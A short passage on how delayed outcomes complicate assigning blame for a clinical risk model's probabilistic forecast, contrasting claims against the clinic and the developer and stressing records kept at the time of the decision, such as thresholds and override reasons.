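Delay makes it harder to assign blame. A single outcome cannot prove that a forecast of a 15% chance was wrong. A patient could more easily show that the clinic used a model nobody had tested on similar people, ignored worsening symptoms or failed to arrange follow-up. A case against the developer would need evidence that the model was poorly calibrated across many patients, and even that would not show which of them had received a bad forecast.

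Both kinds of claim depend on records from the day of the decision. The clinic would need to keep the threshold and the reason for any override, as well as everything that a locked test records. By the time the outcome is known, the psychiatrist may remember being more certain than they were when they made the decision.
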